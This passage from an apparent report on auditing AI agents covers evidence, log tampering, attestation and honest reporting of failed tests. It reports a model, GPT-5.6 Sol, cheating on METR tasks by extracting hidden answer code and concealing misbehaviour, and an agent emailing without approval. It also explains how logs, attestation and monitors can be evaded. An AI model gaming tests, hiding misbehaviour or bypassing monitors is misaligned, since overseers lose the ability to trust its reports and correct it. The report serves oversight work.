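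Wang describes an audit problem as P = (H, O, Q). H is the set of possible histories, O is what the auditor can observe, and Q is the fact to determine. Write O(h) for the evidence that history h leaves and Q(h) for the correct answer in that history. The fact is determinable when, for any two histories in H,

O(h<sub>1</sub>) = O(h<sub>2</sub>) implies Q(h<sub>1</sub>) = Q(h<sub>2</sub>).

If two histories leave the same evidence but have different answers, no rule based on that evidence can be right about both. Zhao's two Novembers are such a pair. Wang gives the example of an agent that uses a licensed dataset and must delete its temporary files afterwards. An auditor who sees only the agent's final output cannot tell whether it deleted them.

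The histories in H depend on who might lie. In the following small example, Q is whether the manager approved the €400 refund.

| History | Did the manager approve it? | Harness log | Identity provider's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Approval | Grant |
| B | No | No approval | No grant |
| C | No | False approval | No grant |
| D | No | False approval | False grant |

If the auditor trusts the shop, only A and B are possible, and the harness log is enough to tell them apart. If the shop might lie, C is also possible. An approval in the harness log could then come from A or C, so the auditor needs the identity provider's log to distinguish them. If the identity provider might help the shop, D is possible too. No record has changed, but A and D leave the same two records, so the auditor can't tell which one produced the approval.

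When an auditor allows for another adversary, the set of possible histories can only grow. If every history in the larger set that fits the evidence gives the same answer, so does every such history in the smaller set. A more suspicious auditor may therefore have to change a verdict from "supported" to "undecidable", but suspicion alone can never change it to "contradicted". *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026), which diagnoses failures among cooperating agents, similarly proves that removing records may make a verdict unknown but cannot reverse it.

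Wang's test catches a problem that a check of the log's fields would miss. Nian and colleagues define a rate, the share of policies that an auditor can decide from the record. A shop could score 100 per cent by adding an approval field to its log, but an approval that the shop wrote itself would not convince anyone who distrusts the shop.

For a finite set of histories, Wang proposes a program that groups them by the evidence they leave. If the histories within each group all have the same answer, the program would return a decision table. Otherwise, it would return two histories that leave the same evidence but have different answers. This could be a practical way for operators to find missing records before an agent runs. But somebody has to list the histories, and anyone who leaves out history C will find that the harness log is sufficient. Wang reports no test of the method on real audits.

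### Remote attestation

An operator might answer a suspicious auditor by proving which software its server runs. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe a general architecture for this, called remote attestation. For the shop's harness, it could work as follows:

1. When the server loads the harness, a protected part of the machine computes a hash of the code. The harness cannot alter this protected part.
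2. The auditor sends an unpredictable number. The protected part signs the hash and the number with a key whose authenticity the manufacturer vouches for.
3. A verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version of the harness.
4. The auditor uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the server.

A successful check is evidence that the server loaded the approved code. It does not show that the code is correct, since an approved harness that logs queued refunds as completed would also pass. It also does not show that the harness received true information or that a customer got any money.

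The result also applies to only one server at about one time. The shop could run an unapproved harness on another server, using the same payment credential. To prevent this, the payment company could release the credential only to an attested harness that cannot export it. The auditor's number shows that the protected part signed after receiving it, but the measurement may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues note that the machine's state can also change immediately after it produces the evidence.

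Attestation also depends on the manufacturer having protected the signing keys and on the hardware keeping them secret. Birkholz and colleagues point out that someone with physical possession of a device can attack it in several ways, so a verifier may trust devices on its own premises and distrust identical ones elsewhere. This complicates auditing, because the operator whom the auditor suspects may own the server.

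An attack called TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, showed that a server's owner can forge attestations from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area inside a processor. An attestation is a signed report of what the TEE is running. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker places a small, cheap device between a memory chip and the motherboard and must also control the core of the operating system. A server's owner can do both. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements, which passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

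SecurityWeek reports that the attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, and that Intel and AMD consider attacks that require physical access outside their products' threat model. Attestation is still useful to an auditor against an intruder who has no physical access. If the auditor suspects the operator, the server should be in someone else's building. The shop could rent it from a cloud company, but the auditor then has to trust that company not to help the shop.

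### What Agent Flight Recorder tested

Agent Flight Recorder, the prototype logger that Bindschaedler and colleagues presented in September 2026, records its checkpoints on a blockchain, so it provides roughly the protection shown in the table's "outside checkpoint" column.

The adversary in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design takes over the agent's server at a time t<sub>c</sub>, and may then edit, delete or reorder log entries or show different logs to different people. They promise to protect entries written before t<sub>c</sub>, and say that nobody can trust entries written after a full takeover. This suits an honest operator who gets hacked. If the operator is dishonest from the start, t<sub>c</sub> comes before the first entry, and the design does not ensure that any entry is true. It can still prevent such an operator from changing earlier entries after lodging a checkpoint.

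The paper also requires at least one of three conditions to hold: the blockchain checkpoints remain available, the verifier's keys and any outside monitors are uncompromised, or a copy of the log exists elsewhere. One condition may not be enough, because an uncompromised verifier with neither a checkpoint nor an outside copy has nothing to compare with a rewritten log. The verifier needs to be uncompromised and have either a checkpoint or an outside copy.

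In the tampering test, the full system detected all 40 simulated attacks, ten of each kind, with no false alarms. For the fork test, the researchers recorded a second version of the log and compared its fingerprints with the checkpoints of the original. Different entries practically always produce different fingerprints, so detection was almost certain if the software worked. The result is useful for checking the software but does not estimate how often the system would catch an inventive attacker.

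The other measurements concern cost and searching:

| Test | Plain log | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to record one event | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Share of results that were relevant when searching for one policy check | 1 of 79 | All |
| Share of results that were relevant when searching for one delegated task | 1 of 13 | All |

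The abstract describes about 48 microseconds as added delay, but the median rose by only about 27 microseconds relative to the plain log. Preparing a checkpoint took about 30 milliseconds, though the system can do this in the background. The search results mainly show the value of separate fields for approvals and delegation. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared searches using these fields with keyword searches of a plain log. They wrote both the failures and the queries themselves, so an investigator facing a real incident might see a smaller benefit.

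The main workload was synthetic. The researchers also replayed 38 events from five real coding-agent runs, but only to measure overhead, and those runs contained no approvals or delegation.

The design does not address several adversaries. It explicitly does not aim to record every action, so an agent that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry. Agents can also communicate through channels that the logger doesn't cover. An operator can lose the stored contents of a log and keep only the fingerprints.

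An operator can also delay checkpoints. At one event per second and one checkpoint per 100 events, a six-hour delay would let the operator rewrite 21,600 events instead of 100. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest monitoring the timing from outside, which requires an outside party to keep watch. The attestation they propose for the gateway would work best on hardware the operator doesn't own, because an operator who owns the server might be able to use a physical attack such as TEE.fail.

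### Convenient exclusions

A vendor can choose a threat model that contains only the adversaries its product defeats. "Detects 100 per cent of tampering" would be a fair summary of Agent Flight Recorder's test, but a buyer who feared a dishonest operator could easily misunderstand it. The paper discloses the test's limits, which a vendor could leave out when advertising the percentage.

A claim can reasonably exclude some adversaries, since an auditor who trusts nobody could not use any record. Which adversaries it can exclude depends on who will rely on it. The shop may reasonably assume its own honesty when it uses a log to find out why a refund failed, but not when it offers the log to a customer who says the shop kept the money. As a rule, operators should include themselves among the adversaries when they make a claim to somebody else.

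Whoever makes a claim should list the adversaries it excludes beside it, in equally plain language. For Agent Flight Recorder, a vendor could write, "The recorder detects changes to entries covered by a checkpoint lodged before an attack. It does not detect actions that bypass the logger or entries that were false when written." A buyer can compare this with the people they worry about.

Listing assumptions also lets an auditor test them. If the shop says that all the agent's requests pass through the gateway, the auditor can run a harmless program in the agent's environment that tries to reach the payment company directly. If the shop says that its staff cannot delete outside records, the auditor can create a test record and try to delete it with an administrator's account. The witness can supply the dates of past checkpoints, which would reveal any long gaps between them.

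An auditor cannot test the absence of collusion in this way. Ownership records and contracts may show that a witness depends on the shop for most of its income, but records that show no such dependence do not rule out a private agreement. The shop should therefore name the parties who would have to collude for the claim to fail. The technical assumptions can also stop holding after they are tested. A shop can block a network route on the day of the audit and open it the next morning, so some of the tests should be unannounced.

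## How should failed tests and limitations be recorded?

Suppose the shop forbids its agent to refund more than €100 without a grant. It tests this rule with 20 scripted customers who press for large refunds. Unknown to the shop, the agent breaks the rule in 5 per cent of such conversations. If the trials are independent, the chance that the agent gets through all 20 without a violation is

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36.

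If the shop runs the suite five times, the chance of at least one clean result is

1 − (1 − 0.36)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.89.

The shop could then publish the clean run and truthfully say that its agent passed 20 trials out of 20. An engineer who suspects a glitch after a failure and reruns the suite until it passes has picked the best of several results, even with no intent to deceive. A report on all five runs would cover 100 trials, and the chance of no violation in 100 is only 0.6 per cent. A pass is therefore weak evidence unless the report states how many times the suite was run.

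Even if the shop ran the suite only once, 20 trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 14 per cent. This is the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound, found by solving (1 − p)<sup>20</sup> = 0.05 for the failure rate p. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one run of the suite in twenty would have no failures. The shop would need 59 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 5 per cent, and 299 to lower it to 1 per cent.

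The bound covers only conversations like the scripted ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a test's questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the larger population of similar questions). If the shop repeats one script 299 times, it learns a lot about how the agent handles that script but perhaps very little about how the agent handles customers.

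### Six outcomes

If a report allows only "passed" and "failed", testers have to mislabel runs that fit neither or leave them out. Six outcome categories cover most cases.

| Outcome | When it applies | Example from the refund test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The run was valid and the agent kept the rule | The agent asked for a grant and waited |
| Failed | The run was valid and the agent broke the rule | The agent refunded €400 without a grant |
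| Inconclusive | The run was valid, but the records do not settle the result | The ledger shows a refund, but the grant log for that hour is lost |
| Invalid run | A fault in the test kept the run from testing the rule | The simulated customer crashed before asking for money |
| Not run | The plan included the trial, but nobody ran it | The budget ran out |
| Out of scope | The plan never covered the question | Whether the agent hands out store credit |

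Testers should name the missing record whether they mark a single trial "inconclusive" or a whole claim "undecidable". In a worked example by Zhao, an authorisation server's log is lost in a storage migration, along with any record of a grant for a certain email. Reporting a violation would be an error, because the grant may have existed. But losing the log is a record-keeping failure, and Zhao advises auditors to report it separately from the verdict.

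The categories matter most when someone calculates a percentage. Suppose the shop plans 50 trials, of which 38 pass, 2 fail, 3 are inconclusive, 5 are invalid and 2 never run. The pass rate is 95 per cent for the 40 trials with a clear result and 76 per cent for all 50 planned. The failure rate for the full plan could be from 4 per cent, if all ten unresolved trials would have passed, to 24 per cent, if all ten would have failed. A reader can work out this range only if the report gives every count.

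"Invalid run" is the easiest category to abuse, because a tester can use it to hide failures. The tester should ask whether the same fault would have led to an exclusion if the agent had passed. In the Hearsay study, Dai and colleagues excluded four attempts with the aider harness because a program that the tasks needed had failed to download. The download failed before the harness started, so the fault could not have depended on the agent's behavior. They kept the files, gave the reason and ran replacements.

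Another exclusion by Dai and colleagues was less clear-cut. When they repeated 28 runs with the harness cut off from the internet, it could not download a list of model settings and capped the model's replies at 4,096 tokens. Seven runs ended after a single call. They set aside the whole batch and reran it with the old limit. This was reasonable, but looking for a fault because results seem odd is riskier than looking because a download failed, since people don't look as hard for faults behind results they like. Keeping the discarded batch lets others check the decision.

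Failures can also differ greatly in severity. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that accuracy scores treat all failures as equal. A single €101 refund without a grant adds as much to an agent's failure count as a €4,000 one, so the shop should record the amount of each.

### What the report should contain

| Field | What to record | Risk if it is missing |
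|---|---|---|
| Prediction and pass mark | The expected result and the threshold, dated before the first run | The tester can call any result a pass |
| Versions | The model, harness, tools, approval step and test suite | Readers apply the result to an agent that nobody tested |
| Attempts | Every run of the suite, including abandoned ones | The published run may be the best of five |
| Exclusions | Each excluded run and the reason | Failures can disappear as "invalid" |
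| Rules changed afterwards | The old rule, the new rule and the results under both | Readers mistake a fitted result for a prediction |
| Known blind spots | Failures that the test could not have detected | Readers take silence for a pass |
| Corrections | What an earlier report got wrong, and who may have relied on it | Other people keep building on the error |

If the shop keeps its prediction in its own files, it could backdate the prediction, just as it could backdate an entry in its own log. An outside timestamp on a hash of the prediction prevents this, but the shop could still timestamp ten different predictions and reveal only the one that came true. A public register prevents that, because outsiders can see all ten entries.

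A pooled score can hide a failure from a buyer as effectively as a missing run. Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, a benchmark by Zhao and others that tests methods for detecting when an agent has more privileges than its task needs. The benchmark uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. One set of rules scores 0.654 overall, but its scores on the six data sources range from 0.411 to 0.961. A trivial method that flags every agent scores slightly higher than the rules on two of those sources. On the source where the rules score 0.961, a method that looks only at the order of declarations scores 1.000, so the rules' high score there reflects how the data was built.

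Toraman's August draft on agent receipts is a good model for the last two fields. It lists what a receipt does not establish, such as whether a named person approved the exact action before it ran. It also corrects two factually wrong sentences from the previous version, shows the wording before and after, and names another draft that had adopted the section containing them. Anyone following that other draft would otherwise have had no reason to look for the correction.

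### False alarms in the Hearsay study

The Hearsay study checked harness records against an outside ledger, which required exemptions for text that harnesses legitimately write themselves. Dai and colleagues named three classes of exemption before they read the 115 clean records from the second set of runs. With those three exemptions, the check wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 records, or 32 per cent.

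Of the 37 false alarms, 27 came from records written by SWE-agent and had a harmless cause. Each run's final tool output was recorded but never sent back to the model, so it could not appear in a ledger of model traffic. The researchers had already exempted this output for another harness, cline. They extended the exemption to SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent and added a smaller one, which reduced the false alarms to 4. Changing the rule for aider reduced them to 1.

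Each change was sensible, and the exemptions depend on a record's structure, not its text. But anyone who adds an exemption for every false alarm will eventually get close to zero false alarms, however good or bad the check is. The rate of 1 in 115 is therefore weak evidence of how the check would do on new records, while 37 in 115 overstates the revised check's false alarm rate. Dai and colleagues reported both figures in their main text. They then ran a test that could replace them, using 84 third-vendor runs with rules fixed in advance, and it produced no false alarms.

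Zero false alarms in 84 runs is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5 per cent, by the formula used for the refund test. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 84 runs came from only fourteen tasks. Adding the 56 clean records from the later cline and opencode runs gives zero false alarms in 140 and lowers the bound to about 2 per cent.

The exemptions can also suppress correct warnings, which a false-alarm rate does not measure. In one altered cline record, a test result had been changed from "failed" to "passed". The check's raw output contained a warning about the change, but an exemption for shortened outputs suppressed it. Dai and colleagues counted this as a miss and left the rule unchanged, because another repair after the fact would have recreated the original problem.

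The researchers were equally strict about human agreement. A language model had judged ten properties of sixteen agent frameworks, and they had set a threshold of 80 per cent for agreement between the model and people. Two annotators agreed with the model on 26 of 33 judgements, or 78.8 per cent. One more agreement would have met the threshold, but it would have been only slightly better evidence, because with so few judgements the 95 per cent interval runs from 62 to 89 per cent. Still, a threshold is useless if researchers can move it after a near miss, and they made no claims about the properties in that sample. They did report one property, whether outsiders can check a framework's record, and the human check for it belongs under "not run".

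For their later experiments, Dai and colleagues registered 59 predictions. Of these, 45 held as written, one held in part, 11 missed, and two depended on a result that never came about. The misses include some that a less careful report would have counted as successes:

- They expected a model that knew the rules to sneak false text past the basic check in at least 30 per cent of attempts. It failed in all 34 attempts that used new text, which was good news for the check but still a wrong prediction.
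- They expected the check to find at least 90 per cent of omissions in opencode's records. The planned script found 3 of 8 because it misread the exported database, and a corrected reading found all 8. The register still lists a miss.
- They expected at least half of 14 runs with falsified test results to end with the fault unfixed. Only 2 did.

The register is useful because a reader can look up what the team expected before each experiment. It is in the researchers' own repository, though, so a suspicious reader would also want an outside timestamp on each entry. The 45 out of 59 figure should not be read as a grade, because researchers choose their own predictions and a cautious team could register 59 that are nearly certain to come true.

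### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures an AI model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR published three time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the largest was more than twenty times the smallest (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Time horizon | 95% interval |
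|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

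Each way of scoring a cheating run needs an assumption that is hard to defend. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Leaving it out assumes that cheating is unrelated to difficulty, but here the exclusions left several of the informative long tasks with no data. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

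A run in which the model cheats is a failure if the test measures whether the model keeps to the rules of a task, but inconclusive if it measures whether the model has the skill to do the task. A time horizon is meant to measure skill, and METR rightly says that none of the three numbers is a robust measurement.

METR's standard rule for cheating predates this result, so if a comparison with earlier models is necessary, 11.3 hours is the figure to use. Reported alone, it would look like an ordinary measurement. METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That conclusion is plausible, but it relies partly on the word of the company whose model METR was testing. Readers can see this only because METR explained why its own measurement had failed.

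### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

A test can also be faulty before anyone runs it. In SWE-bench Pro, models make changes to real software projects, and hidden tests check the results. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken.

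An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents with access to each task's code then examined them several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before they saw the automated analysis. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent), and the engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent). The two reviews also differed on the type of fault, most of all on tests that check too little. For 9.4 per cent of all tasks, this was the label the engineers chose most often, while the agents' review gave it to 4.1 per cent.

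Reporting both counts is better than reporting only the average, since the gap between them gives some idea of how much the result depends on judgement. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If the filter missed broken tasks, the true share is higher.

| Fault | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details that the prompt never mentions | Too low: correct solutions fail |
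| The prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce | Too low: reasonable solutions fail |
| The tests check too little | Too high: incomplete solutions pass |
| The prompt points to the wrong behaviour | Too low: models that follow it fail |

Because some faults raise scores and others lower them, scaling an old score cannot correct it. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. The top score of 80.3 per cent means about 587 passes, so the model that achieved it must have passed at least 75 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Weak tests can explain some of these passes. Others may come from models that guessed or already knew the hidden requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions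 from the projects' histories.

In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark with similar faults. The July audit explicitly retracts that advice, so anyone who followed it can tell that it no longer stands. An operator who cited a SWE-bench Pro score between February and July should also add a correction, because the score is weaker evidence than it seemed, even if every run was valid under the benchmark's rules.

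### Models from other fields

Other fields have dealt with unreported failures for longer, and some have made disclosure compulsory.

| Practice | What it requires | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of clinical trials | A public entry with the design and main outcome, and in many cases the results | By law for many trials in the United States; elsewhere often a condition of publication |
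| ISO/IEC 17025 test reports | The item tested, the method, any deviations from it and marked amendments | Voluntary, unless a contract, regulator or accreditation scheme demands it |
| Safety cases with recorded doubts | An argument that a system is safe, with the evidence and the open objections | Some industries must have a safety case; methods for recording doubts are mostly voluntary |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Nothing; it offers a method for designing assessments | No; it is a voluntary draft |

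The case for registration is strongest in medicine. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration with the published literature. The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Journals did not publish 22 of the other 36, and they published 11 in a form that suggested success. As a result, 94 per cent of the published trials appeared positive, whereas the agency judged only 51 per cent of all 74 positive.

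In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began to refuse trials that had not been registered before the first patient enrolled. A US law of 2007 made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and devices and generally requires results within a year of the main data collection. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) found that only 41 per cent of the trials covered by the law reported on time and only 64 per cent reported at all. Even so, registration lets outsiders see which trials lack results, whereas they cannot ask about a test that an operator never mentioned.

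ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to identify what it tested and how, state that the results apply only to the items tested, and report departures from the method. If the laboratory declares that an item passed, it must document the decision rule, including how the rule treats measurement uncertainty. When it amends a report, it must identify the change. These requirements correspond closely to the fields for versions, exclusions and corrections. They do not cover attempts, because the laboratory owes its report to the customer and normally keeps it confidential. The shop could therefore hire five laboratories and publish only the best report without any of them violating the standard.

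A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. British law requires one for offshore oil and gas installations. Some methods add "defeaters", specific reasons a step in the argument might be wrong, and keep each on file until someone answers it. For the refund rule, a defeater might be that the scripted customers never wrote in Turkish, while a tenth of real ones do.

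A report should give the number of unresolved doubts on its first page, next to the pass rate. The loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, shows what can happen when that number isn't visible. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the contractor preparing the aircraft's safety case had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete. The doubts were on file, but the people who signed off the work did not know how many there were.

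NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced AI 200-2, a draft four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. The draft was open for comment until 6 October, and NIST writes that organisations can apply it "as needed". Zhao quotes its warning that benchmarks often measure proxies, and submitted a comment asking that evaluation records name the object tested. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) suggests that organisations also ask what they did not test, which the draft does not require. A separate NIST draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks and includes practices for reporting results, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also presents as voluntary.

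The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a record of failed tests. For high-risk systems, Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed. Requiring all reports should prevent a provider from running five tests and reporting only the best result. But the documentation goes to authorities, not buyers, and does not have to include a prediction made before the test. The requirement will also take effect only when the Act's other postponed obligations for high-risk systems do.

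### Attackers and honest reporters

Publishing failures can help attackers. If the shop reveals that its agent gives €400 to any customer who claims to be a lawyer, many people will soon make that claim. This is a good reason to withhold the method, at least until the shop has fixed the fault, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of failures. An attacker can calculate from a published failure rate of 5 per cent that 20 attempts have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, but could also find out whether they work by making the 20 attempts.

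The shop can therefore publish the counts and severity at once and delay the details. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. The shop can give an outside party a hash of the full report on the first day to show that it did not rewrite the report during the delay. If some details must stay secret permanently, an auditor can read them under a confidentiality agreement and state whether the omissions affect the conclusions, as METR and Redwood did in their report on the Hugging Face attack.

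Such statements should also say who could remove text. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR writes that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions or tone. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. With these disclosures, a reader can trust what METR published and still wonder whether OpenAI would have let it publish worse findings.

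The other objection is that disclosure punishes honest companies. If one vendor reports two failures in 50 trials and a competitor reports no failures without saying how many trials it ran, many buyers will choose the competitor, even though the first vendor has provided real evidence and the competitor almost none.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI caught and shared incidents of this kind. METR finds this reassuring about OpenAI's ability to detect worse behaviour. METR could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

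Treating a high count of failures as reassuring makes sense when the developer searched hard for them, but it is dangerous as a general rule. If many failures are reassuring because someone found them, and few are reassuring because the model behaved well, no result could count against the developer. A report should therefore state how many runs people or programs examined, and ideally how many planted failures they found, so that readers can judge how thorough the search was. A low count of real violations is good news if the monitors caught 19 of 20 planted ones, but it is hard to interpret if nobody planted any.

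Requiring every company to report its failed tests would remove most of the disadvantage of reporting them honestly. The medical journals jointly began requiring trial registration in 2005, so researchers could not avoid it by going to another journal in the group. A similar rule for agents would have to require failure rates along with the number of attempts, since a count of failures alone would make the company that tests most look worst. The poor record of American clinical trial reporting suggests that such a rule would also need enforced penalties. A large buyer can achieve part of this without a new law by giving every bidder the same form and rejecting any bid that leaves the number of attempts blank.

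## How is one claim checked from start to finish?

Zhao checks one claim from start to finish. In the example, a firm's agent reads, summarises and emails the documents in one legal matter, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao made up the records for teaching and did not run an agent, so the case explains the method but is not evidence of how often agents send unapproved emails.

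### From a statement to a claim

The firm's statement does not specify a policy, period, records or writers. Zhao rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3.

Under P-7, such an email must be covered by a grant from the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count.

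| Record | Writer | Who supplies it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent's own software | The operator | Emails sent, with any grant or confirmation |
| Grant log | The authorisation server | The firm's identity team | Approvals, with the approver, recipient and attachment hash |
| Delivery log | The mail gateway | The firm's IT department | Emails delivered, with hashes that the gateway computed |

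Every external email has to pass through the gateway, so the gateway's delivery log is the second record. The agent log is hash-chained and signed, but nobody outside the operator holds a checkpoint.

The decision rule applies the usual three verdicts. A violation would be an email sent without a grant, so contradicting the claim requires a grant log that is complete for the period in which the server could have issued one. Supporting the claim requires a complete delivery log for March and a valid grant for each of the agent's emails in that log.

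The rewritten claim covers less than the firm's statement. It leaves out the other months and all emails without attachments, so an agent that pasted a confidential document into the body of a message would not violate P-7. A "supported" verdict would therefore not establish the firm's statement. The rewritten claim also sets a stricter standard of approval, because a click in the agent's interface is not enough. If the verdict were "contradicted", the firm could reply that a person did click, so the verdict would not strictly refute its statement. The firm has to raise that objection when it agrees to the decision rule, before the auditor opens any records.

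### Four emails and a configuration

The auditor starts with the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent send email to any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration establishes what the agent could do, but it doesn't record emails, so it can't settle the March claim. The auditor should still report the missing domain limit as a separate finding, because a rule that allowed only the lawyer's domain would have blocked the email that turns out to contradict the claim.

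The gateway lists four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the agent log has entries for three of them.

| Email | Agent log | Grant log | Delivery log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names grant g-5531 | A person approved g-5531 for this recipient and attachment | Same recipient and hash | Conforms |
| tx-23 | A confirmation, but no grant | Complete, with no grant that covers the email | Same hash | Violates P-7 |
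| tx-31 | No grant and no correlation identifier | Lost for that hour | Delivered | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from a shared account | Undecidable |

For tx-19, three separately written records agree. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11 under the account of a user called alvarez, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, at 10:02:15. Zhao assumes that both clocks are right. If each could be wrong by three seconds, the gap would be too short to show which event came first. One of Zhao's recommendations, that the gateway check the grant before it delivers an email, would remove this doubt and also stop emails that have no grant.

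Email tx-23 went to press@example.net on the afternoon of 6 March. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under alvarez's account. The gateway's record shows that the email left, and the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. A complete log contains no grant covering the email, so the email violated P-7.

The auditor has to judge whether the grant log is complete for the right period. Zhao's version of P-7 sets no maximum age for a grant, so someone could have approved tx-23 in February. If grants expire after 24 hours, the auditor needs the log from 15:40 on 5 March to 15:40 on 6 March. If they last 30 days, the log has to go back to 4 February, which is before the period the claim covers.

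The server may have issued a grant for tx-31 and then lost the record. An entry in the agent log would normally include a correlation identifier, a shared reference used to match entries across logs, but this one doesn't. It also includes no grant that the auditor could look up elsewhere.

The fourth email can't be classified because nobody knows who sent it. The agent may have sent it by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If a person sent it, the email falls outside the claim. If the agent sent it and the grant log is complete for the relevant period, it is a second violation. The agent log passes its signature check either way. The gateway could have settled the question by recording which program sent each email.

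One email conforms, one violates P-7 and two are undecidable, so the March claim is contradicted. Further work on the undecidable emails might reveal more violations, but it couldn't change the verdict.

### Confirmation and grant

The confirmation on 6 March doesn't count as approval because the only evidence for it comes from the same software that sent the email. A bug in that software could record a click that never happened, or treat approval of one email as approval of another. For a grant, the person signs in to a separate server, and that server records the approval.

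*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. This Internet-Draft explains how to apply OAuth, a widely used system for delegating permissions, to agents. An IETF working group adopted the draft and in September 2026 replaced it with the group's own version, known as AIMS. Both versions state that confirmations during a task "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be bound to a grant from the authorisation server. The earlier version, from July, also forbids the agent to treat a local confirmation alone as sufficient.

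AIMS is still a draft and creates no legal duty. *WIMSE IETF 126 Meeting Notes* records that several participants supported adopting it in July, while one objected that it conflated definitions. AIMS leaves policy to each deployment, so the rule that a person must approve every email with an attachment comes from the firm's own P-7.

In the OAuth procedure for delegated access, a person signs in to the authorisation server, typically in a browser, and approves the access that the agent has requested. The server sends the agent a code. The agent then authenticates itself and exchanges the code for an access token, which it presents to the service. An agent can also get a token on its own behalf with its own credentials, with no person involved. An auditor who finds a valid token for an email therefore has to check which procedure produced it.

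Kasselman and colleagues suggest requesting approval during a task through a push notification to an app on the person's phone. Yaron Sheffer, who reviewed a June version, considered this too narrow. In comments that Bu (2026) quotes in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*, he pointed out that the agent may already be running on that phone. He also thought the main danger was an agent exceeding its permissions, whereas ordinary two-factor login guards against outside attackers. In the July version, Kasselman and colleagues concede that approvals during a task may need more design work.

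A grant can satisfy AIMS and still be too broad for P-7, such as one that lets the agent send any email for an hour. Salfeld-Nebgen avoids this by tying evidence to one declared action. The hub in that design gives each action a random identifier, which every signed statement must include. It rejects an approval that the agent presents for a different action. For P-7, the declared action would have to include the recipient and the attachment's hash.

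The minimum audit fields in AIMS have a similar gap. Deployments must record:

- the agent's identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if any
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the authorisation decision
- the time and a correlation identifier
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- later revocations or other remedies, and their cause

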